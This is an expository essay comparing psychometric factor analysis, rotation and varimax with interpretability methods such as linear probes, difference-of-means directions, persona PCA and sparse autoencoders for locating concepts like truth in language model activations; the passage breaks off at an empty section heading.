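# Factor analysis and the search for concepts in neural network activations

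## Factor analysis and concept directions in brief

Factor analysis is a family of statistical methods that explain the correlations among many measurements by a smaller number of variables that are not directly measured. Psychologists developed it in the early twentieth century to study intelligence and personality. For example, people who do well on a vocabulary test also tend to do well on a reading test, and a factor such as "verbal ability" is a proposed explanation. Interpretability researchers, who study what happens inside trained neural networks, have a similar task. They record the numbers a network computes while processing text and search them for a pattern that goes with a concept such as truth, honesty or a goal.

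For example, in *The Geometry of Truth*, Marks and Tegmark (2023) gave LLaMA-2 language models simple statements about cities, numbers and Spanish words, and recorded the vector each model computed at the end of each statement. When they plotted these vectors along the two axes of greatest variation, the true statements separated from the false ones. A researcher still has to interpret the direction that separates them.

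The direction could track truth, or it could track how probable the text is. For plain statements about cities, a statement's truth and the probability the largest model gave it correlated at 0.85. But the correlation fell to −0.63 for statements containing the word "not", and a direction fitted to both kinds of statement still worked on other subjects, which is evidence against the probability explanation. The direction could also track wording. *How High Is 0.6?* (2026) reports a check with a classifier that had access only to the wording. It was trained on statements about cities and their negations, then tested on negated statements about Spanish words, and scored 0.50, no better than guessing. The published classifiers, which used the models' internal vectors, had scored 0.96 and 0.99.

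Marks and Tegmark themselves suggested a narrower alternative that is harder to rule out, which is that some models may represent something like "accurate factual recall" rather than truth. *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs* (2026) reports that truth directions are reliable mainly when a statement calls for recall, and become unreliable when its truth depends on intermediate results that the model must first compute. This finding fits "accurate factual recall" better than "truth".

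A network could plausibly develop such a direction because it helps predict text. Ravfogel, Yehudai and colleagues (2025), in *Emergence of Linear Truth Encodings in Language Models*, trained a one-layer toy model on data in which true statements appeared next to true ones and false next to false, so telling the two apart helped to predict the next words. The model first memorised individual facts and only later separated true from false along a line.

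### The common factor model

Psychologists have argued about their own factors in much the same way, using an explicit model. An invented example shows the model's parts. Three people take four tests, and each score is the number of standard deviations above or below the average for all test-takers.

| Test | Ann | Ben | Cora | Loading on factor 1 | Loading on factor 2 | Unique variance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
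| Vocabulary | 1.1 | −0.5 | 0.2 | 0.8 | 0.0 | 0.36 |
| Reading | 0.4 | −0.9 | 1.0 | 0.7 | 0.2 | 0.47 |
| Arithmetic | 0.1 | 0.7 | 1.3 | 0.2 | 0.7 | 0.47 |
| Algebra | −0.6 | 0.6 | 0.9 | 0.0 | 0.8 | 0.36 |

The psychologist sees only the scores. The last three columns belong to the common factor model, which in matrix form is

x = Λξ + ε.

The vector x is one person's list of scores, so Ann's x is her column of the table. The vector ξ (xi) holds her standing on the unobserved factors, say 1.0 on the first and −0.5 on the second. The matrix Λ (capital lambda) holds the loadings, which are the weights of each factor in each test score. The vector ε (epsilon) holds the part of each score that the factors don't explain. The loadings for reading are 0.7 and 0.2, so the factors contribute 0.7 × 1.0 + 0.2 × (−0.5) = 0.6 to Ann's reading score. She scored 0.4, so her ε on that test is −0.2. With p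 tests and m factors, x and ε have p entries, ξ has m, and Λ has p rows and m columns.

The model also assumes that the factors have mean zero and variance one and, in the simplest version, do not correlate with each other. It assumes that the leftover parts do not correlate with the factors or with each other. This last assumption matters most, because it means the factors account for every correlation between two different tests.

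The correlations then follow in a few lines, and Thurstone, in *Multiple Factor Analysis*, published in 1931, went through them by hand. Write the scores on tests a and b as

x_a = a₁ξ₁ + a₂ξ₂ + ε_a and x_b = b₁ξ₁ + b₂ξ₂ + ε_b.

Multiply the two and average over everyone who took the tests. The averages of ξ₁² and ξ₂² are one. The average of ξ₁ξ₂ is zero, and so is every average that involves an ε. What remains is

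r_ab = a₁b₁ + a₂b₂.

Vocabulary and reading should therefore correlate at 0.8 × 0.7 + 0.0 × 0.2 = 0.56, reading and arithmetic at 0.28, and vocabulary and algebra not at all. For a test paired with itself the ε term survives: vocabulary has 0.64 of its variance from the factors and 0.36 of its own, which add up to one. For all tests at once,

R = ΛΛᵀ + Ψ,

where R is the correlation matrix, Λᵀ is Λ with rows and columns exchanged, and Ψ (psi) is a matrix with the unique variances on its diagonal and zeros elsewhere. If the factors correlate, with correlation matrix Φ (phi), the first term becomes ΛΦΛᵀ. *Factor Models in Statistics* (2015) gives the common name for this form, "low rank plus noise": a few factors produce the whole pattern off the diagonal.

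The psychologist estimates Λ and Ψ from R. In practice, four tests are too few to determine two factors, and the usual advice is at least four per expected factor. Even with plenty of tests, R determines only the product ΛΛᵀ, and many different loading matrices give the same product.

### Principal components are something else

Researchers often use principal component analysis (PCA) in place of factor analysis, and statistical software tends to offer both. The first principal component is the weighted sum of the observed scores whose weights, kept to a fixed overall length, maximize its variance. The second has the most variance possible at right angles to the first. Unlike factor analysis, PCA has no ε term and involves no assumption about what causes the scores.

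The four tests illustrate this difference. Their first principal component weights all of them positively, like an overall score, and the second contrasts the verbal tests with the numerical ones. Together, the two components account for 79% of the total variance. The two factors account for only 59%, because the rest is unique to single tests, and the components absorb some of that unique variance. As a result, the components overstate the correlation between vocabulary and reading, giving 0.76 when the true figure is 0.56. The factor model gives exactly 0.56, because it is designed to explain the correlations between different tests.

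Like PCA, factor analysis can use an overall score and a verbal-against-numerical score as its axes. Describing the common factors this way fits the data just as well.

Components also depend on which tests are in the battery, so adding a fifth test changes them. A common factor is supposed to be the same variable whichever tests draw on it. That is a stronger claim, and a more useful one if it holds. However, we can only estimate Ann's factor scores, whereas we can calculate her component scores exactly from her four results.

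In 1904 the English psychologist Charles Spearman proposed that a single general factor, g, plus something specific to each test, could explain the correlations among mental tests (whether g is a real property of minds is still in dispute). With one factor, each correlation is the product of the two tests' loadings on that factor, so for any four tests r_ac × r_bd must equal r_ad × r_bc. In *The Vectors of Mind*, a 1933 address to American psychologists, Thurstone (1934) objected that real tests rarely meet this condition unless they were chosen to. He asked instead how many factors a given table of correlations requires, and showed that Spearman's condition is the special case in which the answer is one. He applied his method to sixty adjectives that 1,300 raters had used to describe people they knew. His 1935 book of the same title set out simple structure, his rule for choosing among axes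 that fit equally well. Over the same period, Karl Pearson (1901) and Harold Hotelling (1933) developed principal component analysis. In an early application of that method to neural networks, Jeffrey Elman used it in 1991 to study the internal states of a small network as it processed sentences word by word.

### Four ways to a direction

Current language models split text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and pass a vector for each token through a stack of layers. This vector is the activation, written h here. At a given layer, h is the token's initial vector plus everything that the components of earlier layers have added to it (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026, *Understanding AI from the Inside*). Researchers call this running sum the residual stream.

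Much work on concepts rests on the linear representation hypothesis. In its strong version, an activation is approximately a weighted sum of fixed directions, h ≈ α₁φ₁ + α₂φ₂ + …, with one direction φ for each concept and weights α that depend on the input. This is the factor model in different notation, with the directions as columns of Λ and the weights as factor scores. Barez and colleagues regard the hypothesis as a useful approximation that holds in some settings and fails in others. Researchers have four main ways of finding a concept's direction.

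A **supervised probe** is a classifier, usually linear, trained on activations with labels such as "true" and "false". Its weight vector then serves as the concept direction. High accuracy shows that the label can be recovered from the activations. Barez and colleagues stress that it does not show whether the network uses that information, as do Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) in *Locate, Steer, and Improve*.

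**A difference of means** needs no optimisation. The researcher averages the activations for the true statements, averages those for the false ones, and subtracts: θ = μ⁺ − μ⁻. Marks and Tegmark found this direction about as accurate as a trained probe and more effective when they intervened on the network. They explain that the two directions can differ when another feature varies in the data along a direction that is not at right angles to the truth direction. Training then tilts the probe away from the truth direction, which reduces interference from the other feature and improves classification, but the probe no longer lies along the direction in which truth varies. The difference of means can be deliberately corrected for the same interference by scoring an activation h as θᵀΣ⁻¹h, where Σ is the covariance matrix of the activations within each class. This is linear discriminant analysis,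 which Ronald Fisher introduced in 1936.

Factor analysts have long made the same distinction. Loadings describe how a factor enters the tests, but factor analysts use different weights to estimate a person's factor score from the tests. In the standard regression method, these weights are ΛᵀR⁻¹, which has the same form as Fisher's. So "the truth direction" can mean either a vector for reading a concept from the activations or a vector along which the activations move when the concept changes. These two vectors coincide only in special cases.

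**Principal components of contrast or persona vectors** come closest to older practice. *The Anatomy of a Truth Direction* (2026) starts with pairs of sentences that differ only in whether they are true. The first principal component of the differences between their activations gives a truth axis without labels for which sentence in each pair is true, so the method doesn't determine which end of the axis corresponds to true.

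In *The Assistant Axis*, Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (2026) had three models answer questions in 275 roles, such as editor, jester or ghost, and averaged the activations over the responses for each role. They then subtracted the overall mean and ran PCA. The first component ranged from fantastical characters to roles like reviewer and consultant, with the models' ordinary assistant manner near one extreme. *Do Linear Probes Generalize Better in Persona Coordinates?* (2026) applies the same procedure to deceptive and sycophantic personas, and scores new activations by their projection on a component.

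**A sparse autoencoder (SAE)** is a second network that a researcher trains on the activations of the first. An encoder E turns h into a long list of feature activations z, most of them zero, and a decoder D rebuilds h from z. Training minimises

‖h − D(z)‖² + λ‖z‖₁, with z = E(h).

The first term penalises poor reconstruction, the second penalises the total size of the feature activations, and λ sets the balance between them. Each feature has its own direction in the decoder, and people name the feature only afterwards, by looking at the inputs on which it is most active. Zhang and colleagues give the usual length of z as 16 to 128 times that of h. This is where the method least resembles factor analysis, since a psychologist wants far fewer factors than tests. Researchers make z this long because of the superposition hypothesis, which holds that networks represent more features than their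 activations have coordinates by letting the feature directions overlap slightly.

### Labels, and the table of correspondences

Probes and differences of means depend on labels. An SAE is trained without them, and PCA doesn't use them either, although in the studies of truth and personas the researcher has already chosen the contrast by choosing the sentence pairs or the roles. Without labels, researchers have to decide which axes to prefer and how many to keep, as factor analysts do. Labels settle the choice of axis, since the direction is whichever one best fits them, but leave open whether "true" in the data set means truth or something that accompanies it there.

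Methods with and without labels sometimes find nearly the same direction. Lu and colleagues also computed a difference of means by subtracting the average role activation from the ordinary assistant activation. Its cosine similarity with their first principal component was above 0.71 at the middle layer of every model (1 would mean the same direction, 0 a right angle). They still recommend the difference of means for other models, because the first component may not be this axis. Supervised methods can only find concepts that someone thought to label, but Barez and colleagues report that these methods often beat SAEs at detecting and steering known concepts, and that PCA did worse than most alternatives on a recent benchmark.

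| Factor analysis | Concept directions |
|---|---|
| Person | Input, such as a statement or a response in one role |
| Test | One coordinate of the activation |
| A person's scores, x | Activation, h |
| Correlation matrix, R | Covariance of activations across inputs |
| Column of loadings in Λ | Difference of means, or an SAE feature's decoder direction |
| Weights for estimating a factor score | Weights of a probe |
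| Factor score | Projection of h on a direction, or an SAE feature's activation |
| Unique part, ε | What the chosen directions fail to rebuild |
| Number of factors | Number of components kept, or size of the SAE dictionary |

Some of the vocabulary is misleading. Lu and colleagues describe how roles "load" on a component, but roles in their study correspond to people in factor analysis, so a factor analyst would call a role's value on the component a score rather than a loading.

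The second row is the loosest match. A psychologist can name a factor by looking at the tests that load on it, because something like a vocabulary test has a recognisable meaning. Coordinates of the residual stream have no such meaning because, as Barez and colleagues point out, no operation in the network singles these axes out. Researchers learn very little from a direction's high loading on the 1,713th coordinate, so they look at which inputs score high on the direction instead. The idea of variance unique to one coordinate also has little meaning, which may be why the field took up PCA and SAEs and largely passed over the common factor model.

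### Three differences that matter later

Interpretability researchers can test a direction by steering, which replaces the activation vector h with h + αv while the model runs, where v is the direction and α sets the strength. Psychologists have no close equivalent, since they cannot add two units of verbal ability to Ann and see how her reading score changes. When Lu and colleagues steered models away from the assistant end of their axis, the models more readily took on other identities. Such an experiment provides evidence that a direction has effects, which correlations alone cannot do. It does not show that the direction has the right name, because the added vector may disturb several features at once or produce the behaviour through a mechanism the network does not normally use.

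Activations have thousands of coordinates, whereas Thurstone had sixty adjectives. With many variables and few strong factors, PCA and factor analysis give nearly the same numbers, so the choice between them matters more for what one claims about the results than for the calculation. Having so many coordinates also increases the risk of overfitting. One of Marks and Tegmark's data sets has 354 statements, and in a space of several thousand dimensions a linear probe can usually separate 354 points perfectly even if their labels are random. Researchers therefore insist on testing probes on new data and comparing them with probes trained on random labels.

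Finally, activations have practically no measurement error. Thurstone divided the unique part of a test into an ability specific to that test and chance error, such as a lucky guess or a bad night's sleep. A network with fixed weights computes the same activation each time it receives the same text, apart from rounding. The researcher's choices can still change the results. When Marks and Tegmark took activations from the last word of each statement instead of the punctuation mark after it, the leading components sometimes grouped the statements by that word, putting those ending in "China" together whether they were true or false.

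## Rotation and the choice of axes

To see why the correlations between tests do not settle the loadings, take any orthogonal matrix R, which turns the factor axes while keeping them at right angles. Since RRᵀ is the identity matrix,

(ΛR)(ΛR)ᵀ = ΛRRᵀΛᵀ = ΛΛᵀ.

The loadings ΛR therefore fit exactly as well as Λ. The factor scores rotate with the axes, from ξ to Rᵀξ, but remain uncorrelated, each with variance one.

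A simplified version of the four tests shows how different two equally good solutions can look. The last two columns are the first two rotated by 45 degrees.

| Test | Verbal | Numerical | General | Contrast |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vocabulary | 0.8 | 0 | 0.57 | 0.57 |
| Reading | 0.8 | 0 | 0.57 | 0.57 |
| Arithmetic | 0 | 0.8 | 0.57 | −0.57 |
| Algebra | 0 | 0.8 | 0.57 | −0.57 |

On the first pair of axes, vocabulary and reading correlate at 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.64, and vocabulary and arithmetic at zero. On the second pair, the same correlations are 0.32 + 0.32 = 0.64 and 0.32 − 0.32 = 0. So one psychologist can report two separate abilities, and another can report a general ability plus a leaning towards words or numbers. Testing more people would not show which is right, because both descriptions imply the same correlations. PCA can't decide between them either, because the two leading components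 of these tests have equal variance (1.64 each), and so does any rotation of them.

Two factors leave one angle to choose, and m factors leave m(m − 1)/2, which is 28 for eight factors.

### Thurstone's rule and varimax

Thurstone proposed choosing the axes on which each test involves as few factors as possible. *An Overview of Analytic Rotation in Exploratory Factor Analysis* (Browne, 2001) lists the five rules for simple structure that he gave in 1947. Each test should have a zero loading on at least one factor, and each of the m factors should have at least m zeros. For every pair of factors, several tests should load on one and not the other, and few should load on both. With four or more factors, several tests should also load on neither. Thurstone meant the first rule as the definition of simple structure, and the other four make the solution stable.

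Thurstone plotted the tests' loadings on two factors at a time and looked for "radial streaks", lines of points running out from the origin. He then rotated the axes to lie along the streaks. He thought no position of the axes would be convincing if the points filled a circle evenly. Plotting the loadings and rotating the axes by hand could take weeks or months.

Henry Kaiser's varimax criterion, published in 1958, let a computer do it. For p tests with loadings λᵢⱼ, varimax is the orthogonal rotation that maximises

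V = Σⱼ [ (1/p) Σᵢ λᵢⱼ⁴ − ( (1/p) Σᵢ λᵢⱼ² )² ].

The bracketed term is the variance of the squared loadings on factor j. This variance is large when a few loadings are big and the rest are near zero. In the four-test example, V is 0.205 on the verbal and numerical axes. It falls as the axes turn and reaches zero at 45 degrees, where all the squared loadings are equal. Varimax therefore keeps the verbal and numerical axes.

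### The box problem

Thurstone tried his rule on objects whose dimensions he already knew. In the first version, he made up twenty boxes and computed twenty functions of their length, width and height, such as squares, logarithms and sums. None of the three factors he first extracted matched a dimension of the boxes, but after he rotated them to simple structure, each factor matched one.

R Documentation's *R matrix for Thurstone's 26 hypothetical box attributes* reproduces a passage in which Thurstone says his laboratory measured thirty real boxes for the second version. He computed 26 functions of their dimensions this time, including products, ratios and diagonals, and again recovered the three dimensions by hand. In one of Browne's reanalyses, which allows the factors to correlate, height loads 0.99 on the first factor and near zero on the others. Height times length loads 0.64 on each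 of the first two factors and −0.01 on the third.

But varimax fails on these data because 23 of the 26 variables depend on two or three dimensions, and varimax works best when most variables depend on one. Browne started it from 100 random positions, and it reached the same wrong answer every time. Some other criteria had a solution that matched the boxes, but they also had other solutions, one of which usually scored better. Browne concluded that nobody could have picked out the matching solution without knowing how Thurstone had built the data.

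One remedy is a weighting scheme, published by Cureton and Mulaik in 1975, that reduces the influence of variables that seem to mix several factors. With it, every criterion Browne tried recovered the boxes. He then constructed twelve variables on which the scheme fails. Ten depend on one factor each, and the other two, which are weak, depend on two factors each. The scheme gives the ten single-factor variables a weight of zero, so the two weak ones determine the axes and the result has no simple pattern. Varimax without the weighting recovers the right loadings for the same variables to three decimal places.

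So simple structure can recover real causes, but each method of finding it relies on its own assumption about how the causes combine. The correlations alone may not show which assumption holds. Cases where the true causes are known are also rare. *Evaluation of Factor Analytic Research Procedures by Means of Simulated Correlation Matrices* names only two others, one with balls and one with cups of coffee, and each is a single demonstration.

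### A preference or an inference

Charles Spearman was an early critic of rotation, and the standard complaint since then has been that simple structure is only a preference for tidy tables. Ertel (2013), in *Factor Analysis*, goes further and calls simple structure a mistake. He argues that human behaviour usually has many causes at once, so a method that assigns each variable to one factor will misdescribe it. His alternative, Varimin, rotates towards complexity, so that each variable can load on as many components as possible. For the four tests, this preference would lead to the general factor and the contrast, which fit just as well as Thurstone's axes.

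There is also a risk of circularity, because psychologists often drop test items that load on two factors. Browne notes a suggestion that they favour items that load on only one partly because the usual rotation programs work well only with those. If so, published factors are simple partly because researchers chose items that suit the programs.

Rohe and Zeng (2020), in *Vintage Factor Analysis with Varimax Performs Statistical Inference*, reply that rotation can estimate something real. Anderson and Rubin's 1956 proof that all rotations fit equally well assumes that the factors have Gaussian (bell-shaped) distributions. James Clerk Maxwell published a theorem in 1860 showing that, among distributions of independent variables, only the Gaussian looks the same after every rotation.

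Suppose we plot people's scores on two independent factors. If both factors are Gaussian with equal variance, the points form a round cloud that looks the same however the axes are rotated. If each factor is instead zero for most people and large for a few, the points form a cross. Most people are at the origin, and most of the rest lie along one of two lines, because few people are extreme on both factors. Rotating the axes visibly tilts the cross. Correlations can't be used to detect this tilt because they depend only on averages of products of two scores, but averages of fourth powers can.

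The relevant measure is kurtosis, the average fourth power of a centred variable divided by the square of its variance. It is 3 for a Gaussian and higher for distributions with heavier tails. If κ₁ and κ₂ are the kurtoses of two independent factors with variance one, then an axis at angle θ to the first factor has kurtosis

3 + (κ₁ − 3) cos⁴θ + (κ₂ − 3) sin⁴θ.

With the variances fixed at one, maximising varimax on the scores means maximising the sum of the kurtoses. The table gives three cases in which both factors have the same distribution.

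| Distribution of each factor | Kurtosis on the true axes | Kurtosis at 45 degrees | Axes varimax gives |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zero nine times in ten, otherwise ±3.16 | 10 | 6.5 | The true ones |
| Gaussian | 3 | 3 | Any |
| Uniform | 1.8 | 2.4 | Those at 45 degrees |

Rohe and Zeng prove that varimax identifies the axes, up to order and sign, if the factors are independent and all heavy-tailed, meaning that each has a kurtosis above 3. They also prove that any variable that is zero more than five-sixths of the time (but not always) has a kurtosis above 3. Thurstone did not know it, but when he looked for streaks and zeros he was checking whether the axes could be found. The argument works for rotating either people's scores or tests' loadings, as long as the entries behave like independent random draws. Rohe and Zeng illustrate it with the words in 300,000 *New York Times* articles. Plots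 of the leading principal components show slanted streaks, and varimax rotates the streaks onto the axes.

The theorem shows that the choice of rotation can be more than a matter of taste. It doesn't justify every rotated factor, because it relies on the strong assumption that the factors are independent. Browne thinks correlated factors are usually more realistic, and few psychologists would expect verbal and numerical ability to be independent. *Causal Representation Learning in Temporal Data via Single-Parent Decoding* (2024) suggests another reason why varimax often works: sufficiently sparse loadings can also identify the axes.

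Independent component analysis (ICA) uses the same idea. *Exploring Interpretability of Independent Components of Word Embeddings* (2022) describes the method as centring the data, rescaling them so that every direction has variance one, and then looking for the axes along which they are least Gaussian. A sum of independent variables tends to be closer to Gaussian than the variables themselves, so the least Gaussian axes should correspond to the original variables. Unlike varimax, many versions of ICA can also use tails lighter than a Gaussian's.

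### Rotating what a network computes

The problem of rotation also affects principal components of activations, because the variance that orders them depends on which inputs the researcher collected. If Lu and colleagues had chosen a different set of roles, their persona components could have pointed in different directions. Principal components must also be at right angles to each other, even though the directions that represent concepts may not be.

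Researchers first dealt with the choice of axes in word embeddings, which assign one fixed vector to each word. *Rotations and Interpretability of Word Embeddings* (2017) compares two models trained separately on the Russian Wikipedia by listing the words with the most extreme values on each axis. The two models' lists overlapped far more after rotation to principal axes than on the raw axes, at least for the leading components, so the raw axes were largely arbitrary results of training. *Post-hoc Interpretability for Neural NLP* (Madsen, Reddy and Chandar, 2021) describes other work that borrowed rotation methods directly from factor analysis. A common test of the rotated axes is to show people the top words on an axis plus one intruder word and see whether they can spot the intruder.

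ICA gave clearer axes than PCA. In *Discovering Universal Geometry in Embeddings with ICA* (2023), one axis had high values for "dishes", "meat" and "noodles", and another for "cars" and "ferrari". "Ferrari" also had a high value on an axis whose top word was "italian", so two axes roughly capture its meaning. Embeddings of different languages had nearly the same axes, which is hard to explain if the axes are arbitrary. But *Understanding Higher-Order Correlations Among Semantic Components in Embeddings* (2024) points out that the components are only approximately independent, so the identification theorems don't strictly apply.

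Researchers can test whether a set of activations has preferred axes. Zhao, Li and colleagues (2025) did so in *Quantifying Structure in CLIP Embeddings* for CLIP, a model that represents images and captions in the same space. They computed the leading components of many images and measured their kurtosis and the highest varimax value that any rotation could reach. They then repeated the measurements after rotating each image's vector independently at random, which keeps the vectors' lengths but destroys any shared axes. ImageNet photographs differed clearly from their randomised copies, but images of pure noise did not (p = 0.62 for kurtosis and 0.81 for varimax). When they removed varimax axes that corresponded to irrelevant backgrounds, a classifier's accuracy on its worst group of images rose by 22.6%.

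Zhao and colleagues rotate the axes so that each image has few large scores. Sparse autoencoders are also trained to give each input few large scores. Psychologists usually rotate the axes so that each test has few large loadings, but there is little reason to want this for the coordinates of an activation.

This preference can hide a concept that is common in the data. Suppose half the statements in a data set are true and half are false, and the truth factor takes the values +1 and −1. Its kurtosis is 1, the lowest possible. If the other factor is an independent Gaussian, the kurtoses sum to 4 on the factors' own axes and to 5 at 45 degrees, so varimax would spread truth evenly over two components. A researcher who applies varimax to a balanced set of true and false statements may therefore miss the direction the set was designed to expose.

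### Reading a concept and changing it

Labels remove the free rotation but leave the choice between a direction for reading a concept and the direction along which it varies. A small example makes the difference exact. Suppose an activation has two coordinates and represents two concepts, with

h = z₁(1, 0) + z₂(0.6, 0.8).

Let z₁ be how true a statement is and z₂ how familiar its subject is, with variance one and no correlation, and let h = z₁(1, 0) + z₂(0.6, 0.8). If a statement becomes truer and nothing else changes, h moves along (1, 0). But (1, 0) is a poor direction for reading truth from h, because h · (1, 0) = z₁ + 0.6z₂, which also depends on familiarity. The dot product of (1, −0.75) with (1, 0) is 1 and with (0.6, 0.8) is 0, so h · (1, −0.75) is exactly z₁. The direction in which h moves as truth changes is therefore 37 degrees from the direction used to read truth exactly.

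The directions (1, 0) and (1, −0.75) have different effects when used to steer the model or delete a concept. Adding (1, 0) raises z₁ by one and leaves z₂ unchanged. Adding (1, −0.75) raises z₁ by 1.56 and lowers z₂ by 0.94, so the model would treat the statement as truer and its subject as much less familiar. Removing the part of h that lies along (1, 0) leaves (0, 0.8z₂), which does not depend on z₁, the truth factor. Removing the part along (1, −0.75) leaves (0.6z₁ + z₂)(0.6, 0.8), from which another probe can still partly recover truth.

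Brain researchers met this problem before interpretability researchers did. Haufe and colleagues (2014) called the reading direction a filter and the direction of variation a pattern. Fel, Kowal and colleagues (2026) apply the distinction to neural networks in *Shaping & Monitoring Models through their Internal Representations*. As in Fisher's discriminant, the best linear filter is Σ⁻¹ times the pattern, up to scale, but Σ is now the covariance matrix of all the activations. In the example, Σ has rows (1.36, 0.48) and (0.48, 0.64), so the pattern (1, 0) gives the filter (1, −0.75). Multiplying a filter by Σ gives back the pattern, and *An Examination of Task‐Evoked fMRI Data Processing in Functional Connectivity* uses this conversion for classifiers of brain scans. With a full set of filters, one can also recover the patterns by inverting the matrix that contains the filters, as *A toolbox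 for decoding BCI commands based on event-related potentials* does for brain signals.

A difference of means is a pattern, provided that the other concepts are balanced between the two groups. A probe's weights are a filter. Fel and colleagues place both on a single scale by looking for the unit vector v that maximises

R²(v) · V(v)^γ,

where R² is the squared correlation between the concept and the activations' projection on v, and V is the variance of that projection. At γ = 0 the answer is the least-squares probe, at γ = 1 it is the difference of means, and as γ grows it approaches the first principal component. They tested the scale on photographs of birds, penalising a classifier for using the background along each direction in turn. Accuracy on the worst group was lowest at the probe end, at 61% to 63%. It rose quickly from there, levelled off between γ = 1 and γ = 2, and then fell.

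In real models the gap between the two directions can be much wider than 37 degrees. In *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers*, Mehrafarin and Konstas (2026) took activations from a model's step-by-step reasoning and inserted them into a run in which the model had to answer immediately. They trained 150 probes to predict which activations would produce the right answer. The median cosine similarity between a probe's weights and its pattern was 0.30 for LLaMA 3.1 8B and 0.23 for Qwen 2.5 7B, which puts them more than 70 degrees apart. The patterns and the differences of means agreed at 0.99, but this adds little evidence because their agreement is close to a mathematical identity. Stronger evidence came from retraining each probe on different subsets of questions. The least similar pair of weight vectors had a median cosine of 0.82 to 0.84, compared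 with 0.99 for the patterns, because the noise that a probe has to cancel varies with the sample.

### Correlated concepts

The example assumed that truth and familiarity don't correlate. Factor analysts who allow correlated factors use two matrices. The pattern matrix Λ holds the weight of each factor in each test with the other factors held fixed. The structure matrix ΛΦ, where Φ holds the correlations between factors, gives the correlation of each test with each factor. Suppose that verbal and numerical ability correlate at 0.5 and that vocabulary has pattern loadings (0.8, 0). Vocabulary doesn't depend on numerical ability, but its structure loadings are (0.8, 0.4) because it depends on verbal ability, which correlates with numerical ability.

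Concept directions behave in the same way. If truth and familiarity correlate at 0.5, the covariance of h with z₁ is

(1, 0) + 0.5(0.6, 0.8) = (1.3, 0.4).

A difference of means computed from such data lies along (1.3, 0.4), and steering with it would change familiarity too. The "pattern" of Haufe and colleagues, when computed for one concept at a time, is a column of what psychologists call the structure matrix. It matches the psychologists' pattern only if the concepts are uncorrelated in the data. To get the psychologists' pattern, a researcher can balance the data set or include both concepts in one regression. *Beyond Decodability* (2026) proposes such regressions, called "encoding probes", which predict activations from properties instead of properties from activations.

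Thurstone's generation also had an equivalent of the filter. They rotated "reference axes", each at right angles to every factor but its own, just as (1, −0.75) is at right angles to (0.6, 0.8). Rotating these axes by hand worked well enough. Browne reports that when rotation was done by computer, the factors tended to collapse into one another, until Jennrich and Sampson found a way in 1966 to simplify the pattern loadings directly.

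### Angles between directions

Researchers often use cosine similarity to judge whether two concepts are related. In the example with uncorrelated concepts, the patterns have a cosine of 0.6 and the filters, (1, −0.75) and (0, 1.25), have a cosine of −0.6. Weighting the filters by Σ gives zero, which is the actual correlation between truth and familiarity. *Gauge Freedom and Metric Dependence in Neural Representation Spaces* (2026) makes the general point that a cosine depends on the chosen inner product, which is the rule for measuring lengths and angles.

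A language model's output allows an even wider choice of axes than rotation does. The model scores each possible next token by taking the dot product of its final activation and a vector for that token, called the token's unembedding. Applying any invertible matrix A to the unembeddings and its inverse transpose to the activations leaves every score unchanged, as *The Lattice Representation Hypothesis of Large Language Models* (2026) describes. Since A can stretch as well as rotate, the model's predictions alone do not determine the angles between unembeddings or between activations.

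Park and colleagues proposed a "causal inner product", under which concepts that can vary independently are at right angles. *When Language Representations Interact* (2026) gives the usual version, which weights by the inverse covariance of the unembeddings. *Toward a Flexible Framework for Linear Representation Hypothesis Using Maximum Likelihood Estimation* (2025) reports that this inner product also converts directions among the unembeddings into the matching directions among the activations. Park and colleagues found the predicted right angles in real models, but *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (2026) reports a later objection that random concepts are nearly at right angles too, which weakens this evidence. In 4,096 dimensions, two random directions typically have an absolute cosine of about 0.016, so a value near zero is little evidence about the concepts.

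The choice of inner product also affects steering. Many vectors raise a probe's reading by the same amount, and *FishBack* (2026) derives the one that disturbs the activations least under a given measure. This is the probe's weight vector if the measure is ordinary length, and Σ times the weight vector, which is the pattern, if the measure is length relative to the natural spread of the activations. Using the wrong measure adds much disturbance only when it is off by different amounts in the different directions the concept occupies.

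The clearest evidence that this matters in practice comes from probes for different kinds of truthfulness. *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis* (2026) compares pairs of probes by the plain cosine of their weights and by a cosine weighted by the covariance of the test data. The weighted cosine predicted almost perfectly how well a probe would work on another kind of data (R² = 0.98), while the plain one did much worse (0.56, and as low as 0.01 in some conditions). The weighted cosine predicts well because it is the correlation between the two probes' scores. The activations had 8,192 coordinates but varied along fewer than 100 effective dimensions, so most of a probe's weights had almost no influence on its scores. Two probes can therefore point in quite different directions and still rank statements in nearly the same order.

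## Sparsity as a rule for choosing features

A sparse autoencoder has no labels to fix its axes, so its training objective has to fix them. Dorrell (2026), in *How Optimality Structures Sparse Dictionaries*, writes out the usual objective, reconstruction error plus a penalty on the feature activations, with its constraints. Up to a constant, training looks for the feature directions d₁, d₂, … and feature activations z that minimise the average over inputs of

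‖h − Dz − b‖² + λ‖z‖₁, with every zⱼ ≥ 0 and every ‖dⱼ‖ = 1.

The columns of the matrix D are the feature directions, and researchers call the whole set a dictionary. The vector b is a constant offset. The directions need a fixed length because training could otherwise make a direction ten times longer and its activations ten times smaller, which would cut the penalty without changing the reconstruction. Feature activations cannot be negative, which reflects the idea that a feature is either absent or present to some degree. A popular variant, the TopK SAE, drops the penalty and keeps only the k largest feature activations for each input.

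A small example shows how the penalty determines the feature directions. Suppose that half the inputs have the activation (1, 0) and half have (0, 1). If the feature directions are also (1, 0) and (0, 1), each input needs one feature at strength 1, so the penalty is λ. If we turn the directions 45 degrees clockwise, (1, 0) needs both features at 0.71. Its reconstruction is still perfect, but the penalty rises to 1.41λ. The input (0, 1) now needs a negative feature activation, which isn't allowed under the constraint. A penalty on the squares of the feature activations would be the same for both solutions, because 0.71² + 0.71² is also 1.

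In Thurstone's simple structure, each test has few large loadings. The sparsity penalty in an SAE instead favors few active features per input, and a feature's direction can involve every coordinate. Increasing the penalty's weight, λ, makes feature activations sparser but worsens the reconstruction, whereas varimax simplifies the loadings without changing the fit.

Ertel objected that simple structure assumes how causes combine, and the same objection applies to sparsity. Dorrell proves that in an optimal dictionary, no feature is active only when another is. A network might well represent "animal" and "mammal" separately, but "mammal" would be active only when "animal" is, so an optimal SAE can't keep both in that form.

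### When a sparse dictionary is unique

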